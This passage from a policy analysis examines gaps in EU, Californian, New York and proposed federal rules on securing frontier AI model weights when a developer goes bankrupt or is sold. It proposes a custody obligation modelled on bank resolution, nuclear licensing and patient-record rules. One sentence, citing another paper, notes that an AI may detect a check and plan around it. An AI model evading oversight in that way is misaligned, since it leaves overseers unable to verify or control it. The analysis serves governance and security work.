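The biggest gap for a sale is in the definition of a developer, which covers only someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A company that buys only the weights falls outside this definition unless it has trained or begun training a frontier model of its own. After a share purchase, the developer is still bound, and its new parent's revenue may turn it from a small developer into a large one.

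The law is less clear about a buyer that then fine-tunes the model. The original training counts towards the 10²⁶-operation threshold for a frontier model. But the definition of a developer refers to computing power that "the person has used", so a buyer that makes small adjustments would probably still not be covered.

### New York's RAISE Act

The governor signed the final version of New York's law in March 2026, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law's text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) closely follows SB 53 and uses the same definitions of developers and incidents, so theft of weights counts as an incident only if it injures somebody. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and fines rise to $3 million for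 repeat violations.

Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has a rule about sales. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement names the company, three contacts and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5% of it. The developer must renew it every two years, if the information changes materially, and "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred".

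This would inform the state that a model had changed hands, which neither SB 53 nor the EU's code expressly requires. It doesn't require notice before the sale or let the state block it, so the buyer may already have the weights by the time the state learns of the sale.

It's also unclear who would file a statement after a sale of the weights alone. The buyer isn't a large frontier developer if it never trained a frontier model, and the seller may no longer need to file if it has stopped operating a frontier model. A developer that should have filed and didn't faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $90,000 for three months, which is small compared with the price of a leading model.

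The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so it might not cover weights stored unused on a server in another state. The office can require further reports by regulation, so it could ask developers to announce a planned sale, but it probably couldn't extend the law to buyers who don't meet the definition.

Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier developers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

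### Congress's three bills

None of the main federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. The earliest is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to committee on 23 July.

The July text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), improves on the state laws in three ways that matter for a failing developer:

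- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt.
- Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow their frameworks, which must cover the security of nonpublic weights.
- A developer's size depends on the previous 36 months. It counts as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in that time.

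The longer period keeps a shrinking company covered. Suppose a developer earned $600 million in 2026 and spent $2 billion on AI, evenly through the year, then earned and spent very little. It would stop being large under California's test on 1 January 2028, but under the July bill it would remain large until the end of July 2029, if it still existed.

Large developers would also have to register with the Commerce Department, so the department would know who owns them, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. Registrations and incident reports would go to a new under secretary for AI security (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside the company (*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*). But the bill defines a developer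 as an entity that has trained or started training a frontier model, which leaves the same gap for a buyer of weights.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two stronger bills as well. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each bill would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The comparison doesn't cover weight security, transfers of weights or insolvency, so it's unclear how far the newer texts deal with these.

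Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This could help when a developer is sold, but the effect would depend on whether the seller's approval passes to the buyer or the buyer must apply again.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The developer couldn't lay these evaluators off, and they would probably notice if its security team disappeared. The government could also require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues discuss that power as a way to limit automated AI research, so it may not cover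 the people who guard weights. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately.

### How the rules compare

The table leaves out the newer federal bills because their treatment of weights is unclear.

| | Must the developer secure its weights? | Does insolvency end the duty? | Does it bind a buyer of the weights alone? | Who learns of the change? |
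|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, to an "adequate" level | No, while the provider exists | Probably, if it offers the model in Europe | Nobody, specifically |
| EU code of practice | Yes, until publication or secure deletion | No, while the signatory exists | Only if it signs | The AI Office, if risks are no longer acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, by following its own plan | No, but falling revenue can | Only if it has trained a frontier model | The public, within 30 days, if the plan changes |
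| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, by following its own plan | No, but falling revenue can | Only if it has trained a frontier model | The state, when the model's ownership changes |
| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Yes, by following its own plan, with yearly audits | Falling revenue takes up to three years to matter | Only if it has trained a frontier model | The Commerce Department, through registration |

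### One developer's failure, day by day

Suppose a private Californian developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and sells access to it in Europe, California and New York. It has signed the EU's code and earned $600 million in 2026, but it runs out of money in 2027.

| Date | What happens | Duties that apply | What none of the laws requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | It dismisses its security team | EU: keep security adequate and reassess the framework. California and New York: follow the published plan, or publish a new one within 30 days | A minimum number of security staff |
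| 20 March | A former engineer copies the weights, and nobody is hurt | EU: probably an incident report under the code, if the developer notices | A report to California or New York |
| 1 April | It files for bankruptcy | The same duties continue | Telling an AI regulator about the filing |
| 1 July | It sells the weights to a new shell company and shuts its service | EU code: protect any copies it keeps. New York: renew the disclosure statement, if it still needs one | Checking that the buyer can protect the weights |
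| 2 July | The shell company stores the weights on a rented US server | None | Any security at all |
| 1 January 2028 | The seller's 2027 revenue was under $500 million | California and New York: report incidents that injure people | A safety framework, or a fine for failing to report |

On 1 March the developer is probably already breaking the law in Europe, and in California and New York too if its published plan promised a working security team. But somebody has to find out and act within the four months before the sale. A dismissed engineer could report the company to California's attorney general. In New York, if one of the three named contacts was on the security team, the developer would have to update its disclosure statement, which might alert the state.

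The theft on 20 March could become reportable in October if somebody then uses the stolen copy to injure people, because the theft would then meet both states' definition of an incident. The seller would have to report it once it discovered the connection, but by then it may have no staff left to do so. The shell company would have no duty to report, because it never trained the model.

From 2 July these laws place no security duty on the holder of the weights, though export restrictions or a condition in the bankruptcy court's sale order might still apply. If a large frontier developer had bought the weights instead, its own framework would probably cover them. If the shell company offered the model to Europeans, it would probably become a provider, with a duty under Article 55 to secure it. That duty gives a careless buyer a reason to stay out of the European market, and it could do so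 while keeping the weights on a poorly guarded server.

Selling the weights inside a new subsidiary, as 23andMe did with its customers' data, would produce the same result. The subsidiary would not have trained any models, so after the sale it would probably not meet either state's definition of a developer.

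## Which custody obligations have been proposed, and would they work?

A *custody obligation* is a legal or contractual duty to keep weights secure, hand them only to a qualified holder, or delete them. If the duty followed the weights to every new owner, a shell company couldn't lawfully buy a dangerous model and leave it on a badly guarded server. Nobody appears to have published a complete proposal for such a duty in AI, though researchers and campaigners have proposed parts of one. Banks, nuclear plants and hospitals already have similar duties.

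### Proposals for AI developers

Several proposals would have the government supervise developers more closely. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should regulate large developers as companies, including how they protect their models and secrets, instead of regulating particular models. They point out that a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Similarly, a safe model can become risky overnight if its developer dismisses its security team.

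Their sample rule would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. It works badly when a developer collapses or is sold, because a collapsed developer stops spending and soon falls below the threshold, and a buyer that only stores the weights never reaches it.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the US advocacy group ARI, has the same weakness. It would give each leading developer a team of federal examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. The government could issue emergency orders that take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless it asks a court to extend them. An examiner who saw the security team leave could probably use this power to get protections restored. But the blueprint has no rules on insolvency or the sale of weights, and it covers only developers that spent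 at least $100 million on training in the past year.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) suggests starting with contracts in which developers agree to outside supervision and to terms for what happens if they withdraw or restructure. Investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers would deal only with developers that had signed. The paper concedes that these contracts bind only developers willing to sign them and that the most powerful systems will need legislation. Even a developer that signed willingly would be hard to hold to its contract once bankrupt, because it may have no investors or customers left to lose.

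Liability and insurance could give developers a financial reason to guard their weights. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) proposes making developers liable for very large harms if they publish weights or fail to secure them. A company that can't pay has little to fear from liability, so *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends compulsory insurance, as nuclear plants have. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect the developers they cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimated that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would have bankrupted most AI start-ups at the time. In a 2025 paper cited by *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), Friedman suggested making frontier developers share liability that one of them can't pay.

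Insurance may not help after a bankruptcy, because many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If a failed developer stops paying premiums in June and somebody uses its stolen weights in October, the policy may not cover the harm. A custody rule would need to make developers pay for several years of insurance in advance.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning the two companies into public laboratories if they fail financially, with no payout for investors or executives. Anthropic has since gone public, so its failure isn't imminent. Nationalisation could keep together the teams that guard the weights, though some staff might refuse civil service pay. It wouldn't help when a small developer fails, because no government is likely to nationalise one.

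The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that custody and access matter more than formal ownership. It predicts that the US government will gain control in stages, through reporting rules, then conditions on release, then priority access. It names four events that could speed this up: a model with dangerous new abilities, a major project that regulators discover too late, military dependence on AI, and a foreign breakthrough. A developer's insolvency isn't among them, and it isn't one of the three emergencies that *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses to test the government's readiness. The plans, drills and resident inspectors which that paper proposes would still help in an insolvency.

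There seem to be no detailed proposals for AI that cover some parts of a custody obligation, namely resolution plans, compulsory escrow of weights, duties that bind a successor, and official approval of buyers. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from bank regulation, but it addresses misuse, loss of control and risks that build up across the industry. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) connects customers' planning for the loss of an AI supplier with British and EU rules for financial firms, and advises firms to design systems that can switch between suppliers. If customers could switch, a custodian could turn off a failed developer's model sooner.

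The best evidence on the missing parts comes from other fields, but *Who Can Say No?* warns that analogies with older industries fail because AI moves faster, crosses borders, can do irreversible harm, and may detect a check and plan around it.

### How regulators wind up large banks

Since 2010, US law has required the largest banks to write *resolution plans*, which explain how the authorities could wind them up without harming the public. Regulators can reject a weak plan, demand that the bank hold more capital and eventually order it to sell parts of its business. If an insured bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can take it over immediately and run its business through a temporary *bridge bank*, using a fund that banks pay into.

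In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed it the next morning. The bank had filed its first resolution plan only three months earlier. The FDIC's authority and money helped most. The agency kept the bank's staff by offering them 45 days' work at one and a half times their pay, and it found a buyer in less than three weeks. But the government also had to guarantee deposits above the normal insurance limit. Protecting those deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, cost an estimated $16 billion. The FDIC recovers that money through a special charge on larger banks.

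Switzerland had a plan for handling a failure of Credit Suisse, but when the bank neared collapse in March 2023, the authorities arranged a sale to UBS instead. They feared that using the plan would unsettle markets.

A developer's resolution plan could list the copies of the weights, the key-holders, and the cloud contracts that must continue. The experience of 2023 suggests that such a plan has limited use unless somebody can act on it the same day and has the money to do so. The developer's plan would need far less money than a bank's. Paying the $0.5-million-a-month security team in the earlier bankruptcy example for 45 days, at one and a half times the normal rate, would cost about $1.1 million.

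### Money and buyers for nuclear plants

Nuclear plants need guarding and dismantling after they stop earning money. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore requires owners to guarantee the money for this in advance, usually by paying into a trust they don't control. Owners must report on the fund at least every two years.

Other nuclear rules deal with problems that also arise with weights:

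- An owner must notify the commission as soon as it files for bankruptcy.
- Nobody can take over a plant's licence, even by buying the company that holds it, without the commission's written consent.
- A lender can have a mortgage on the plant but can't take possession unless it gets a licence or transfers the plant to somebody who has one.

The rule on buying the company would close the subsidiary loophole that 23andMe used, and the rule for lenders would stop an unqualified lender from acquiring weights by bidding its debt at auction.

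FirstEnergy Solutions, which owned three nuclear plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania, went through bankruptcy from 2018 to 2020, and the plants kept running. The case shows that strict rules on transfers needn't prevent a reorganisation, though one bankruptcy can't show that the rules would always work.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the commission found shortfalls in the trust funds for more than 20 reactors. A reactor's owner has decades to make up a shortfall, but an AI developer can go from its first important model to bankruptcy in a few years. A fund for weights would therefore need most of its money by the time the developer finished training.

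### Patient records and patients

The US Bankruptcy Code has custody rules for hospitals. Section 351 applies when a trustee can't afford to store patients' records for as long as the law requires. The trustee has to follow these steps:

1. Publish a notice giving patients and insurers 365 days to claim the records, and try to contact each of them directly during the first 180 days.
2. Ask the relevant federal agencies to take any unclaimed records, though they can refuse.
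3. Destroy what remains, so that nobody can recover it.

Section 351 gives the trustee a clear default when nobody wants the property. Weights would need a shorter timetable and paid guards while the trustee waited, because a year of weak security could be worse than deleting them immediately. Section 351 also assumes that patients have a right to their own records, whereas there may be nobody outside the company with a right to a copy of a dangerous model.

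Section 333 protects patients while a bankrupt hospital stays open. The court must order the appointment of a *patient care ombudsman* within 30 days of the filing, unless it decides that patients don't need one. The ombudsman reports at least every 60 days and must alert the court if care is getting significantly worse. An equivalent for AI could monitor security throughout the case, whereas the consumer privacy ombudsman advises only on a sale.

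The bankruptcy of Steward Health Care, which had 31 hospitals when it filed in May 2024, showed the limits of this role. Steward closed two Massachusetts hospitals about five weeks after announcing the closures, even though the case had an ombudsman and state rules called for 120 days' notice. An ombudsman can warn a court that a security team is about to leave, but someone else has to pay to keep the team.

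### UK special administration

For water companies, energy suppliers, railways and some other essential services, the UK replaces ordinary administration with *special administration*. The administrator's first duty is to keep the service running, even if creditors would get more from a quick closure. The government or regulator can start the process, and creditors must give them a chance to step in before starting an ordinary administration.

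Bulb, an energy supplier with about 1.5 million customers, entered special administration in November 2021. The government funded it to keep supplying customers until Octopus Energy took them over in December 2022. The official cost forecast reached £6.5 billion, mainly because wholesale energy was expensive. Prices then fell, and Octopus repaid nearly £3 billion by late 2024. The scheme protected customers, but the government took on a large and unpredictable bill.

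An administrator with a similar duty to protect weights could keep paying security staff even if a lender objected. But the duty would have to put security ahead of keeping the service running, because shutting down some models may be the safest choice.

### Securing Soviet nuclear material

The breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991 is the largest case of a custodian collapsing while it held something dangerous. Soviet strategic nuclear weapons were left in four separate countries, Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Many guards and scientists went unpaid, and some sites had poor records of their nuclear material. In 1992 an employee of a Russian institute stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts, keeping each theft within the losses that the institute treated as normal.

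The US Congress had responded in December 1991 with a programme proposed by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The Defense Department's part cost roughly $8 billion over two decades and paid to move, secure and dismantle weapons. Related programmes paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, so they had less reason to sell their skills abroad.

By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had no nuclear weapons left. The programme helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads in all. In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a poorly guarded plant in Kazakhstan to Tennessee, with Kazakhstan's consent and in return for payment. Diplomacy and security guarantees contributed to these results along with the money. Russia ended most of the cooperation in 2014, which shows how much such a programme depends on the holder's consent.

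Flying the uranium to Tennessee meant that nobody could steal it from Kazakhstan, but buying a model's weights would remove only the copies the seller handed over. The part of the programme that would transfer best to AI is therefore paying the people who know where the copies are, before those people leave.

### A possible obligation

The table combines these models into one possible law. The numbers are illustrative.

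| Part | Possible rule | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those shown in tests to give real help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks, until public models give the same help | The EU code's exemption for models less capable than public ones |
| Who must comply | Anyone holding the weights, including a trustee, lender or shell company | Nuclear licences |
| Trigger | An agreed sale, a bankruptcy filing, less than six months' cash, or the loss of a third of the security team | Notice of a nuclear owner's bankruptcy |
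| Custodian | One that the regulator has approved and the developer has named in advance | Bank resolution |
| Money | A trust that the developer fills before it first uses the model | Nuclear trust funds |
| Rank against creditors | The trust stays out of creditors' reach, and any shortfall comes out of the sale price before lenders are paid | Hospital closing costs, but with a higher rank |
| Transfer | Only with the regulator's written consent, including when the company itself is sold | Nuclear licences |
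| Default if no buyer qualifies | The custodian seals the weights, then reviews every two years whether to destroy the key | Patient records |

The rule on who must comply is the most important change from current law, which mostly binds companies that train models. It is also the most intrusive change, because it regulates possession. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that strict rules on possessing powerful models could seriously threaten personal liberty. That worry is much weaker for a rule that covers a few closed models held by companies than for one that covers everyone who has downloaded a model.

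The trigger for a custody obligation needs careful wording. Section 525 of the Bankruptcy Code stops the government from revoking a licence solely because its holder is bankrupt or hasn't paid certain debts. In *FCC v. NextWave* (2003), the Supreme Court relied on it to stop a regulator from cancelling a bankrupt company's radio licences over missed payments. A rule that merely moved the weights to a safer holder might be lawful, but Congress could avoid a dispute by writing an exception to section 525. It could also use triggers that come before bankruptcy, when the developer still has staff and cash.

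The trust would have to cover six months of the earlier example's security team, at a cost of $3 million, and then ten years of sealed storage, key-holders and checks. If those cost $200,000 a year, they add $2 million. The developer in that example spends $6 million a month, so saving the full $5 million over two years would take about 3.5% of its spending.

If the trust runs short, the custodian's place in the order of payment matters. Under section 503 of the Bankruptcy Code, a hospital's closing costs, including the disposal of patient records, count as *administrative expenses*. The estate pays these before ordinary debts, but a lender with collateral still comes first. Suppose a lender is owed $30 million and its only collateral is the weights, which sell for $20 million. If the estate has nothing else, a custodian owed $2 million as an administrative expense may get nothing. If the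 law gave the custodian first claim on the sale price, it would get its $2 million and the lender would get $18 million.

Existing bankruptcy law might help. Section 506(c) lets a trustee charge a lender for the necessary cost of preserving its collateral, to the extent that the lender benefits. That could cover guarding the weights before a sale, but not sealing a model that nobody will buy. Lenders also often make debtors give up this right in return for access to cash.

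The regulator should base its consent to a transfer on the buyer's security, finances and real owners, and any later buyer should need consent too. A 30-day limit on the regulator's review would fit even a short timetable, such as the 80 days Character.AI planned between filing and closing. The regulator could approve several bidders before the auction so the winner wouldn't have to wait.

Once the weights are sealed, the regulator needs to know that the custodian still has them. *Proof of retention*, a proposal about retired models, suggests that companies publish cryptographic proof that they have kept the weights, perhaps starting when they first release the model. Outside auditors could later check that the weights still match the published proof. This would reveal whether a custodian had lost the weights, but not whether it had secretly copied them.

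Such a law would have changed the outcome for the imaginary Californian developer that dismissed its security team on 1 March 2027 and sold its weights to a shell company in July. The custodian would have stepped in after the dismissal and had up to 19 days to secure the keys before a former engineer copied the file. The shell company couldn't have bought the weights without showing that it could protect them. The law would not have helped if the engineer had copied the file in February, and it would be hard to enforce against a developer that moved its weights abroad beforehand.

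### What lenders and small developers would pay

Lenders would probably charge more interest, because the custody obligation would reduce the number of possible buyers and require custody costs to be paid before lenders' claims. Suppose a developer borrows $100 million and has a 10% chance of defaulting each year. If the obligation reduces what the lender would recover in a default by $15 million, the lender's expected loss rises by $1.5 million a year, and it would need to raise the interest rate by about 1.5 percentage points to compensate.

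That is a real cost, but outsiders now bear part of it as a risk of theft. Good custody also protects the lender's collateral. If the rules were fixed in advance, lenders could account for them when pricing a loan, as they do for nuclear plants. The change would hardly affect developers that rely on investors instead of loans.

Small developers would find the cost harder to bear. The $5 million trust would equal half the annual budget of a company that spends $10 million a year. But most small developers would be exempt because their models aren't dangerous enough. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* also proposes lighter rules for smaller developers, and *Who Can Say No?* suggests that small developers share supervisory services.

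Exempting small developers would leave out the companies most likely to fail, and some of them might still build a dangerous model, especially if training gets cheaper. A shared fund would make the obligation more affordable. If 20 developers have covered models and each has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, an average of one would fail each year. At $5 million per failure, each developer would pay $250,000 a year. But AI companies may fail together when investors lose confidence. Three failures in the first year would cost $15 million, three times what the fund had collected, so the fund would need a reserve or a government loan.

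A developer that can't afford even $250,000 a year probably can't afford to guard a dangerous model either. It could hand the model to a better-funded company or delete it.

### Would a shared custodian be too tempting a target?

A custodian holding the weights of ten failed developers would attract more capable attackers than any one of those developers did. Suppose ten separate holders each have a 3% chance of theft each year, while a well-funded shared custodian has a 1% chance of a break-in that exposes all ten models.

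| | Ten separate holders | One shared custodian |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of models stolen per year | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one theft | 26% | 1% |
| Chance of losing all ten at once | Almost zero | 1% |

With these figures, the shared custodian is safer on average, but a bad year would be much worse. If being well known raised its chance of a break-in above 3%, it would also be less safe on average.

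Much of this danger disappears if organisations other than the custodian hold the encrypted files and the split keys, and each model has its own key. An attacker who broke into the custodian would then learn where everything is held, which would help them plan a theft, but they wouldn't get a model. The protection is weaker while a model is still serving customers. A law could therefore approve several custodians and limit how many running models each may have.

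### Would state custody give governments too much power?

A government that collected failed developers' models could use them for surveillance or cyberattacks, or give favoured companies access. Some critics already object to much milder state involvement. In June 2026 the former White House AI adviser David Sacks warned against nationalisation while criticising a proposal for public stakes in AI companies, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. According to Quartz, critics say the US government's stakes in companies distort competition and reward political closeness. Foreign customers might also stop trusting a developer that its government partly owned.

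Schneier and Sanders take the opposite view, that democratic oversight would make AI more open and responsive to the public. Whether it would depends heavily on which government is in charge and whether courts and legislators can restrain it. A sealed model might outlast several governments, so the rules need to be safe even under a bad one.

The regulator could approve custodians and veto buyers while private and academic bodies held the keys, so the government wouldn't need to hold the weights itself. If opening the file took three of five key shares and the government held only one, it couldn't open the file alone. The law could also forbid anyone to run a sealed model without a court order. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests similar limits on the regulator it proposes, including a narrow legal purpose, oversight boards and powers that expire. None of these measures would reliably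 stop a government that used emergency powers against the key-holders, which is a reason to have some key-holders in other countries.

A more practical objection to a state takeover is that the lab's staff may not stay. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard stresses how fragile a leading lab is and how much it depends on unwritten knowledge. The Cairo Review similarly argues that a nationalised lab in China could fall behind if it lost its best researchers. This objection is strong if the government wants to keep developing better models, but weaker for custody, because guarding a finished model takes far fewer people than building the next one.

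### Are old weights worth guarding?

Schneier and Sanders note that leading models lose their commercial value within months, and that open and Chinese competitors are only a few months behind. Guarding an old model achieves little once anyone can download an equally capable one. This objection is right for most failed developers, and the custody obligation shouldn't apply to their models.

The developers of open models may leave material on biological weapons out of their training data. A public model could then match a failed developer's model at programming and mathematics but give much less help with a weapon. The regulator should therefore compare the models on the specific abilities that made the failed developer's model dangerous, and end the custody obligation as soon as a public model has them too.

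If public models usually catch up within a year, nearly all the benefit of custody comes in the first months after a developer fails, when its staff are leaving and bidders are asking for access. A law that took a year to appoint a custodian would then be almost useless. Protecting the weights for only six months would achieve most of what a permanent duty could.

### Would a promised rescue encourage risk?

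If developers expect the government to look after their models, they may spend less on security and take more financial risks. Banking has long had this problem, and large depositors may have learned from the 2023 guarantee that they needn't worry about which bank they use. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that obligations should grow with a company's importance to society, to keep AI companies from becoming "too big to fail".

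A custody obligation preserves the protections on the weights file without saving the company. Shareholders can still lose everything, managers can lose their jobs, and the developer has already paid for its own custodian. The developer therefore has less to gain from being reckless than a bank that expects a bailout. A shared fund would restore some of the incentive to be reckless, because careful developers would pay for careless ones. The fund could charge more to developers with weak security or little cash, as deposit insurers do with riskier banks.

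Customers could become careless too. If a hospital knows that a custodian will keep a failed developer's model running, it has less reason to prepare a replacement. A fixed six-month limit would still give it a reason to prepare, but only if the government enforced the limit when the first hospital asked for more time.
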